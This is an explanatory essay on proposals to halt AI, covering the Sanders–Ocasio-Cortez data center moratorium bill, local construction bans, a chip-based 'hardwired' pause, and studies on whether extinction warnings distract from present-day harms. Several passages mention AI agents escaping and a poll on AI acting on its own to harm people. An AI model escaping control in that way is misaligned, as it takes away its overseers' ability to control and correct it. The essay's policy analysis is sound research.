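David Krueger is a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. In November he called for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, wrote that the fate of humanity might depend on it. He also pointed to a growing number of cyberattacks and thought a similar crisis in biosecurity could follow. The cyberattacks are already harming people, but he wants the moratorium mainly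 because of what might come next.

### An example with invented numbers

Very high stakes alone don't settle whether a campaign is worthwhile. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and has a 1 percent chance of happening if nobody campaigns for a moratorium. If a campaign cut that chance by one part in a thousand, to 0.999 percent, it would save 80,000 lives on average.

The same campaign delays laws on present-day harms by two years. Those laws would have protected 500,000 people a year from a serious injury, such as a wrongly stopped benefit payment or a fake nude image sent round a school, so the delay results in a million more injuries.

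To compare the two, somebody has to decide how many of these injuries are as bad as one death. If the answer is 100, saving 80,000 lives is worth as much as preventing 8 million injuries, and the campaign does eight times as much good as harm. In general, it does more good than harm when:

chance of catastrophe × fraction of that chance the campaign removes × harm of a catastrophe > harm from delaying other laws

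The table changes one number at a time. It counts everything in injuries, with each death equal to 100.

| Change from the first case | Chance of catastrophe | Campaign's effect on that chance | Expected injuries prevented | Injuries from delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Cuts it by 1 part in 1,000 | 8 million | 1 million | 7 million fewer injuries |
| Catastrophe is less likely | 0.01% | Cuts it by 1 part in 1,000 | 80,000 | 1 million | 920,000 more |
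| Campaign is weaker | 1% | Cuts it by 1 part in 20,000 | 400,000 | 1 million | 600,000 more |
| Delay lasts 20 years | 1% | Cuts it by 1 part in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 million | 2 million more |
| Campaign backfires | 1% | Raises it by 1 part in 1,000 | −8 million | 1 million | 9 million more |

Some philosophers would also count the people who would never be born after an extinction. That makes the harm of a catastrophe so large that the comparison favors the campaign at almost any probability, which raises the problem of Pascal's mugging again. Others reject the whole method because they don't think any number of small injuries can be as bad as a death, or because they don't think officials may sacrifice identifiable victims for a statistical gain.

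The example also treats the campaign as all or nothing, but a committee decides how to spend each hearing day. If its members learn most of what they need to know about catastrophe in the first three days, they may do more good by spending the fourth on hiring software. A person could therefore accept every number in the table's first row and still want the fourth day spent on present-day harms.

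### Which numbers people dispute

People disagree most about the probability of extinction. Soares says many AI researchers now put the risk from a rush to superintelligence at 10 percent or more, and his own estimate is higher. At a risk of 50 percent, the campaign in the example would be worth a two-year delay if it cut that risk by one part in 400,000.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University and has written several books on AI, calls extinction by AI a "made-up risk" that people know from films, though he has suggested that something like AGI may already exist. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that he would rank the risk of extinction with that of aliens landing tomorrow. If that means one chance in a million, even a campaign certain to prevent the catastrophe would not be worth the delay in the example.

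People who agree that the risk is high may still disagree about how a campaign would affect it. The blogger Scott Alexander supports working for a global pause but objects to a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters tell worried companies and countries to stop even if their rivals continue, and tell worried employees to quit. Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, in which case survival would depend on how careful the leading companies are. By then, the campaign might have driven the people most worried about safety out of those companies. This is the last row of the table, where the campaign raises the risk, so a higher probability of catastrophe doesn't strengthen the argument for it.

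Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he writes that if someone is helping to build a thing that might kill everyone, the obvious first step is to stop, and then to tell everyone else to stop. He also thinks it is obvious that resignations with public warnings work. Jacob Coxon's resignation drew attention, but neither man can yet show whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

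Critics who make the distraction argument mostly dispute how much harm the delay does. They think the harm is large and already happening, while Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of it. If campaigns delay nothing, nobody needs the priority argument to answer the charge of crowding out.

The example leaves out the harm the halt itself could do. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. Most later technologies needed electricity. Counting this harm could reverse the result. At a 1 percent risk, a halt that was sure to prevent the catastrophe would save 80 million lives on average. If it also held back medicines and economic growth that would have saved 100 million, it would do more harm than good, however little the campaign for it cost. Grace answers that people would not forget about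 something so useful, so they would get the benefits later. This is a good answer for future generations, but patients who die during the halt would never get those benefits.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The other case for a halt needs no such trade-off, because its supporters want to halt AI partly to protect the people it is harming now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, 2026. In the announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), Ocasio-Cortez blamed the absence of federal legislation for sexual deepfakes and other present-day harms. That was not quite right, because Congress had passed the Take It Down Act the year before, but platforms did not yet have to meet its removal deadline.

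The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center from the day the bill became law. AI companies could still train new models in data centers that were already running. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones might count.

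A site is an AI data center under the bill if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", another term the bill does not define. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either racks that each receive at least 20 kilowatts or liquid-cooled hardware, which are features of modern AI computing. The second test would cover a large new data center even if its owner said it was for something other than AI.

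The moratorium has no end date. Before construction could resume, Congress would have to pass one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure that they are "safe and effective" and pose no danger to working families' health, to people's privacy and civil rights, or to "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth with the public;
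- new data centers do not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject them;
- they receive no government subsidies and create union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so Congress itself would judge whether it had met the conditions. A later Congress could lift the moratorium without meeting any of them, because an ordinary law can repeal another.

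The condition on product approval covers both future catastrophe and present-day harms with a single test. American law requires new medicines to be "safe and effective", and here the same standard would apply to hiring tools, companion chatbots and frontier models. Such a review could do more for a rejected job applicant than any halt on construction. But the bill leaves it to a future law to create a reviewer and decide how much evidence a company would need.

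The bill's findings, which explain why Congress is acting, rely heavily on the industry's own predictions. They quote Amodei on the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Oracle's Larry Ellison on constant surveillance, and Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". They also cite the 2023 pause letter, the 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. No finding mentions deepfakes, fraud, biased decisions or chatbots that harm children. On present-day harms, the sponsors wrote more in the bill about data centers and work than about AI products themselves.

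Two parts of the bill would take effect without further legislation. The Department of Energy would publish a report every three months on each AI data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures. The Commerce Department would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running AI at scale, to countries without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws on all these subjects, so the ban would probably cover American allies as well as China. The sponsors said the ban would stop a global race to eliminate jobs or to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

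### Halts by towns, counties and states

While the federal bill was pending, local governments imposed their own halts. Sanders's office counted more than 100 communities with data center moratoriums in March 2026. Between 2023 and the end of June 2026, more than 300 temporary or permanent bans were enacted, most of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). In California, at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans were passed or proposed between June and late October (Ortiz, 2026, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*), a total that includes proposals and is therefore higher than the number of halts in force.

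In the November elections, people in at least 38 jurisdictions voted to limit or ban data centers, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026). National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* pointed out that many of the local measures were narrower than a ban. Several applied only to sites above a threshold such as 25 megawatts, or only for a period such as 180 days.

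States have been slower to adopt moratoriums. New York imposed the first, an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers using at least 50 megawatts. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*.

Even places that profit from data centers have imposed halts. Loudoun County in Virginia, part of an area known as Data Center Alley, stopped taking applications for new data centers and electrical substations for 12 months from September 15, 2026, because its supervisors wanted time to finish revising their rules. According to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*, the county has 245 data centers in operation or under construction, and expected the industry to bring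 in $1.3 billion, 40 percent of its revenue, in its 2027 budget.

Cornell University researchers studied four major American power grids and found that the higher energy costs linked to AI data centers in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* described the study alongside the Texas city's December vote. The council cited utility costs, the environment and grid reliability, and plans to use the 90 days to strengthen its rules.

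### Leverage, or a burden on other laws

Local halts are the best available evidence that stopping construction can produce specific protections. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that towns have increasingly imposed them before any developer proposes a project, to gain time to write rules on land, water and electricity. A developer who wants to build then has a reason to help the town finish its rules. But a halt isn't always necessary. In Fort Worth, a city commission made 19 recommendations, including water-saving cooling systems and noise limits, while the city was still considering whether to pause construction.

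The federal bill would use the same kind of pressure to get a much longer list of laws passed. A company that dislikes a proposed rule on electricity prices now gains from every month that Congress fails to act. Under the moratorium, the company would lose money during the delay because it could not build. Its lobbyists would then have to help pass the required laws or persuade Congress to repeal the moratorium without them. They would probably try repeal first, so the strength of the pressure would depend on whether the moratorium's supporters kept their majority.

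The bill provides no leverage until it passes, and a Congress ready to stop all AI data center construction could probably pass several of the protections directly. The halt would be most useful if members agreed that AI needed rules but disagreed about what they should be. They could pass a short bill now and debate the details while construction was paused.

The bill's text does not stop Congress from passing a separate law on electricity bills or product approval, and that law would work even if the moratorium's other conditions remained unmet. The bill's extra conditions are a political burden, because each one gives somebody a reason to vote no, including members who want safety testing but oppose a requirement for union jobs. Nat Purser, who had called the bill a grab bag, argued in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that a pause is no substitute for governing AI. Defending the whole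 package also takes time that its sponsors could spend on its most popular parts. However, nobody has documented a specific protection that failed because of this burden.

The bill has made little progress. At the end of August, LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) listed Sanders as the only sponsor and the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day he introduced it. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with eight Democratic cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) showed that version also in committee at the end of August. Neither version had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

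Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders introduced the bill, and ArcaMax reported in March that it was unlikely to advance. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, attacked Republicans for their votes on data centers but remained skeptical of a ban, according to NOTUS's *A Democratic Reckoning on Data Centers Is Coming*. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that likely Democratic presidential candidates also avoided backing Sanders's call to pause AI.

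The elections gave them reasons to reconsider. According to Krueger, Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor of Texas after a campaign focused on an immediate data center moratorium, and New Hampshire's Republican governor won reelection after calling for one. But President Trump has championed data centers and could veto a federal moratorium, so for the next two years the bill is more likely to influence candidates' promises than to restrict construction.

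### Objections from the left and the right

The social theorist Michael Kwet thinks the bill's demands are too small. In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he argues that workers will have to fight endlessly for wages and job security as long as corporations own AI, and that a later government could undo any limits on surveillance. He wants workers and communities to own the technology. He also disputes the bill's emphasis on the environment. By his figures, AI data centers will produce less than 1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2035 even with high growth, although he accepts that they can do serious local harm, as in Memphis.

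Kwet's figures usefully correct claims about the climate, but they don't address higher household electricity bills. His remedy is also much further from becoming law than the moratorium. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) makes a more modest objection from the left, calling blocking data centers a "tempting shortcut" that would not bring AI's development under democratic control.

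On the right, the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* likens the bill to unilateral disarmament amid constant cyberattacks. Chinese hackers had already used freely downloadable AI to break into Taiwanese government websites, so a halt in the United States would come too late to keep such tools from attackers. The article also doubts that treaties are effective. There were five recognized nuclear powers when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took effect, and four more countries have built nuclear weapons since. The article argues that mainly American military protection stopped others from doing so.

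"Disarmament" is too strong a word for a bill that would leave every existing American data center running. The export ban would also slow countries that depend on American hardware. But China makes its own chips and could keep building while American companies stopped. Four new nuclear powers in more than half a century could also count as a modest success for the treaty, unless American protection fully explains why there were so few. This objection also challenges the priority argument, because a halt that rivals ignore may do little to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

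### Buildings or chips

Krueger tries to answer that objection with a different kind of halt. He supports a pause on AI itself and thinks that stopping new data centers isn't enough. He and 26 other researchers have proposed a "hardwired" pause that targets AI chips. Today's chips can both train new models and run finished ones. Under the plan, manufacturers would stop making these and switch to "inference-only" chips, which could only run approved models. Anyone who stole or smuggled the new chips could not use them to build a stronger model.

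A government that wanted to cheat would have to hide many of the old chips or make new ones in secret. Krueger says inspectors could find and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, and secret production would be extremely difficult because the chips are so complex to make. He concludes that the plan would not require trusting China. China would still have to agree to the plan or be forced to comply, since inspectors would need access to its data centers.

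Krueger reads the November votes as support for this kind of pause. The ballot measures dealt mostly with power demand, the size of sites and the community's say in approving them. A CBS News exit poll gives his reading some support, because voters who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose data centers near them. But the poll doesn't show that these voters would accept a new data center if its chips could run only approved models.

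The choice of target matters a great deal for people harmed today. Inference-only chips also need buildings, water and electricity, so Krueger's plan could stop the development of stronger models while a household near a new data center kept paying higher utility bills. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill could spare that household while companies trained stronger models in their existing data centers. Whoever approves models for Krueger's chips could refuse those that make sexual deepfakes, but only if the rules covered more than catastrophic risk. Even then, people could still run such models on their home computers.

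## Whether warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about present-day harms

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found that warnings that AI may wipe out humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their worry about the harms AI causes now. The two University of Zurich political scientists tested the distraction argument in 2024, which predicts that someone who has just read such a warning will care less about biased hiring software than someone who hasn't.

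### Three experiments with headlines

The two researchers recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered all three studies, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not easily pick out convenient results afterwards.

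In each study, the researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead-in, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

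In Study 1, participants rated "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a given problem or to be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that participants were mixing up how probable a problem was with how much it would matter, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood (whether the problem would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 3 included all three ratings.

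The existential headlines did change people's views of existential risk. On a five-point scale, the capability rating for existential risk rose by 0.28 in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, with adjusted p-values of less than 0.005 and 0.01. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment accounts for the researchers testing 69 hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. On a ten-point scale in Study 3, the rise was 0.31, but the adjusted p-value was 0.25, so the evidence for even this effect was mixed.

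The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
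| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven ratings rose, though only the rise in Study 1 was statistically significant. If anything, reading about extinction seems to have made people see AI as slightly more dangerous in general.

The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and its unadjusted p-value was below 0.005. In Study 3 the same rating rose slightly. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way for that rise, so it is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 but not with a fall of 0.1. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one immediate harm, whereas everyone in Study 3 was American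 and rated all of them. With this many comparisons, chance is probably the best explanation for the fall, but a real effect among British participants would also fit the results.

In Study 3, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so a person who expected a disaster in 2045 would have given a low rating. Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally, which is strange if they took "existential" literally. This may partly reflect the scale, since someone who rated the impact of mass unemployment nine out of ten could rate human extinction only one point higher.

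### Headlines, campaigns and political action

Hoes described the result more cautiously than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Her wording does not rule out a loss of alertness under other conditions, and a moratorium campaign differs from the experiments in several ways.

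The headlines described a danger, while a moratorium proposal also offers a remedy. A voter who comes to support a halt on AI might assume it would deal with deepfakes too, and lose interest in a separate law against them even if still as worried about them as before. The experiments compared different accounts of what AI might do, so they can't show whether a proposed halt has this effect.

Participants also read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey, while Americans in the autumn of 2026 heard about rogue agents and extinction for weeks. Repetition could strengthen an effect or make people stop paying attention. In real life, an extinction story may also replace another story, but the extinction headlines in the experiment replaced nothing, because the control group read no headlines.

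The survey questions may have kept respondents from neglecting immediate harms. Asking people to rate bias in AI reminds them of it, even if they would not otherwise have thought of it that day. Respondents could also rate every risk highly. Asking them to rank the risks would be a stricter test, because one risk can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in their first two studies. They also asked participants how important other social problems were, and whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. Study 2 added questions about support for AI policies. But the results in the body of the article cover only capability, likelihood and impact, so its conclusion is about what people think of AI's dangers, not what they would do about them. Even a rise in signatures would be hard to interpret, since someone worried about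 either deepfakes or extinction could sign a petition for "responsible AI development".

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. They suggest that this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the risk involves them personally. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilize. Most of the team work for organizations that try to influence the public, so they have a practical interest in knowing what works. They did not test whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present-day harms.

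If warnings of extinction rarely move people to act, they probably don't draw many volunteers away from other causes either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, calls the Zurich result good news but still advises campaigners who want public pressure on politicians to start from what people already care about. A campaign that took this advice would spend much of its time talking about present-day harms.

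Studies of longer exposure are scarce. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people before and after a book talk at Harvard on existential risk from AI in March 2026, with matched answers from 89 of them. A talk is closer to a campaign than five headlines are, but the audience had chosen to attend. The survey measured how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how much priority they gave to preventing one, so it can't show whether they came to care less about other issues.

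No other team appears to have repeated the Zurich experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like, treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that warnings of catastrophe distract individuals from present-day harms. The review leaves open whether such warnings affect policy agendas, funding or what regulators focus on.

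### Worry and attention during the pandemic

Psychologists were debating a more general version of this question long before ChatGPT. In the 1990s Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. She developed the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Later work, including her own, found that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change.

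The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because a frightening new threat arrived everywhere within weeks. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Answers to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

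Interest in a subject can evidently fall sharply while opinions about its seriousness barely change. Before the pandemic, 0.145 percent of the British tweets in the study contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064 percent did, a drop of more than half.

Weber later examined worry and attention separately with Sisco, Constantino and other colleagues. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), they used data from the United States, Italy and China and found that as attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

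An earlier poster on the project, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues' *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about COVID-19 grew tended to become more worried about the climate as well, which the team summed up as "worry begets worry". The effects in the surveys were tiny, though. In the preprint of the same title, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases went with a rise of 0.01 in worry about climate change, a fall of 0.01 in how much people said they thought about it, and a rise of 0.06 in worry about the economy.

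Measures of online behavior show much larger shifts than surveys do. Spisak, State and colleagues, in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analyzed every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020 and found that their index of links about climate change fell by about 80 percent. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer Twitter posts about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. People can stop posting about a subject while still thinking about it almost as much, which may explain why the survey effects are so much smaller.

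Some evidence still favors Weber's original idea. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analyzed emotional words in nearly 24 million tweets about climate change. Expressions of fear and anxiety declined when COVID-19 surged, even after accounting for news coverage, natural disasters and political events. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. But if the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, the remaining climate tweets would sound calmer even if no one had become less worried about the climate. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

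Hoes and Gilardi measured something much closer to worry than to attention. Their result fits the pandemic research well, but it provides almost no evidence on whether people have a finite pool of attention. A mother could be exactly as worried about sexual deepfakes in October 2026 as she was in June, yet spend the month reading and talking about Jacob Coxon's resignation. She would give a pollster the same rating of her concern, but she would not write to her legislator about deepfakes.

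It is unclear how well the comparison with COVID-19 applies to AI. The pandemic closed schools and killed people's relatives, so it must have drawn far more attention than any warning about AI has. In the poster by Sisco and colleagues, more attention to COVID-19 was also associated with less attention to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic was directly affecting. Stories about rogue AI agents might similarly lead people to think about voice-cloning scams, since both involve AI and computer crime, but they seem less likely to draw attention to a welfare agency's old software.

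Concern about climate change was also decades old by 2020. Evensen and colleagues suggest that it may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, because attitudes grow more stable as a subject becomes familiar. Fear of losing one's job to a machine is probably just as stable. Fear of chatbots that encourage self-harm is much newer and might be easier to displace.

### What Americans said in 2026

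Polls can't show what people would have thought without warnings of extinction, but they can show whether concern about present-day harms is high while such warnings are widespread. In September 2026 the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults about both kinds of problem. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

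Around 80 percent of respondents called each of the two goals "extremely" or "very" important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Most said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the reporters that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also worried about killer robots like those in *The Terminator*.

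As in the Zurich experiments, though, respondents could rate every concern as important. The order can change when they have to choose one. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a Politico poll from early 2026 in which 29 percent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent chose blackouts and 21 percent chose job losses. In the same poll, 37 percent said they would support a new data center in their area, but only 23 percent would if it added $5 a month to their energy bill. The poll was taken months before OpenAI's agents escaped, so it can't show whether electricity costs remained the top concern afterwards.

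Jobs worry people in nearly every poll. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,064 adults in May also found that a majority expected job losses. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a September survey of 2,051 adults, most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. The second worry covers both voice-cloning scams and terrorism with biological weapons, so it includes both present-day harms and possible catastrophes.

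People became more uneasy about AI during the same years that warnings of extinction became common. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how they felt about the spread of AI in daily life, and 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021. Because the question is about daily life, the rise is some evidence that talk of distant disasters has not made people complacent about the AI around them. But millions of people also started using chatbots in those years, and they may have formed their opinions from experience.

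People may report high concern about AI in a poll but rarely think about it. Very few Americans name AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem, as one would expect if this is common.

### Slowing AI or stopping it

Majorities say that AI is moving too fast. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 63 percent said it was advancing "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll that September, 64 percent said its development was "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". The polls used different wording and answer options, so small differences between them mean little, but the share who said AI was moving too fast was nearly the same before and after the summer's hacks.

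Other results vary more between polls. YouGov (2026) found in early May that 71 percent thought AI was moving too fast. In its late-May poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said so. The AP-NORC poll found a much wider gap, at about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. President Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced some Republicans by then, or the difference may come from the questions.

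People can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a broad moratorium. In the September CBS News survey, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop it to stay competitive, and had to do so faster than China, but they also wanted AI to slow down. These wishes conflict unless China slows down too, and pacing proposals are meant to solve that coordination problem.

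Advocacy groups have asked more specific questions. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters preferred required safeguards to either no regulation or a ban. Most of its questions made people choose between two options after hearing the best objection to each, which is harder than agreeing that safety matters. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked 2,000 adults about superhuman AI, and 64 percent said nobody should develop it until it is proven safe. The institute campaigns for this position, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. But the finding can be consistent with the CBS poll, because a person can want companies to hold off on superhuman AI and still want AI that finds new medicines.

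## Whether lawmakers, news media and funders neglected present-day harms

The Zurich experiments suggest that people can worry about rogue AI and deepfakes at the same time. But newscasts have limited airtime and legislatures can hold only so many votes, so news outlets, lawmakers and foundations are more likely than voters to neglect one AI problem because of another. These institutions also leave records that researchers can count.

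### Why agendas have less room than worry

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, Zhu (1992) used the limits on news space to argue that public attention is zero-sum, meaning one issue can gain only if another loses. American network newscasts in the early 1990s ran for about 22 minutes and had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times usually carried about eight. Cable channels and newsletters were adding more material, but their audiences had no more time. People named no more than four or five important problems on average, even when pollsters let them list as many as they liked.

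Zhu tested the idea on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession, comparing weekly counts of news stories from June 1990 to April 1991 with polls on the country's most important problem. News about the deficit and news about the war each drew concern away from the other issue. But news about either one raised concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about their effect on the economy. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competition, although two of those four were not statistically significant.

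Later research mostly supports the idea that issues compete. Zhu and Winson Peng studied about 60 years of American public opinion and found that issues competed more than they helped each other or coexisted, according to CityU CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022). In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park also found that some subjects displaced others in South Korean news, blogs and tweets after the 2014 Sewol ferry disaster.

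The recession result may be the most relevant to AI. War news increased attention to a related subject, and news about escaped AI agents might likewise increase attention to data breaches or to when people can sue an AI company. An unrelated subject, such as farm policy, could lose attention instead.

Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that attention to a problem almost always uses up space on the government's agenda, so a warning that would lead to action in a quiet year may get nowhere in a busy one. But governments can work on many problems in parallel, because specialists in separate committees and agencies handle them. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, describes a hard limit that comes later, a "serial shift" in which lawmakers have to stop dealing with many issues at once and take up one at a time in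 order to decide anything. Separate committees can hold hearings on chatbots and bioweapons at the same time, but the Senate has to vote on bills about them one at a time.

If that is right, crowding out should be easiest to see in a single legislature's final votes, and it might not show up at all in a count of bills introduced in fifty states.

### Grunewald's evidence from 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald complained that people on both sides of the distraction argument asserted their answers without looking at evidence. He then gathered the data that Swoboda and colleagues later relied on. He worked in AI governance and described himself as closer to people worried about existential risk.

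Grunewald drew on five kinds of evidence: recent policy, Google searches, the Twitter followings of advocates who work on present-day harms, grants to their organizations, and a comparison with environmentalism. He considered each weak by itself, but together they gave him some reason to think that talk of existential risk had not, so far, taken attention or money from present-day harms.

His policy evidence was mainly President Biden's executive order and a series of bipartisan bills in Congress on subjects such as deepfakes and workers' rights. But at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held that November, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, but not much. Catastrophes cross borders, so they suit an international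 summit, and the organizers had said that existing international efforts and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. That defense is reasonable, but it depends on those governments having dealt with these problems. A summit with four round tables also has a nearly fixed amount of attention to divide, which is unusual in politics.

His search data needed a statistical model, because ChatGPT had made people search for nearly everything about AI. In the model, interest in a topic such as copyright depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other causes that the data don't include. Interest in AI generally also raises interest in existential risk. After allowing for this, the model estimates how far searches for a topic move when searches about existential risk rise by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually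 vary. These are five of the 14 topics:

| Search topic | Estimated effect, in standard deviations | 95% interval | Change in searches after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
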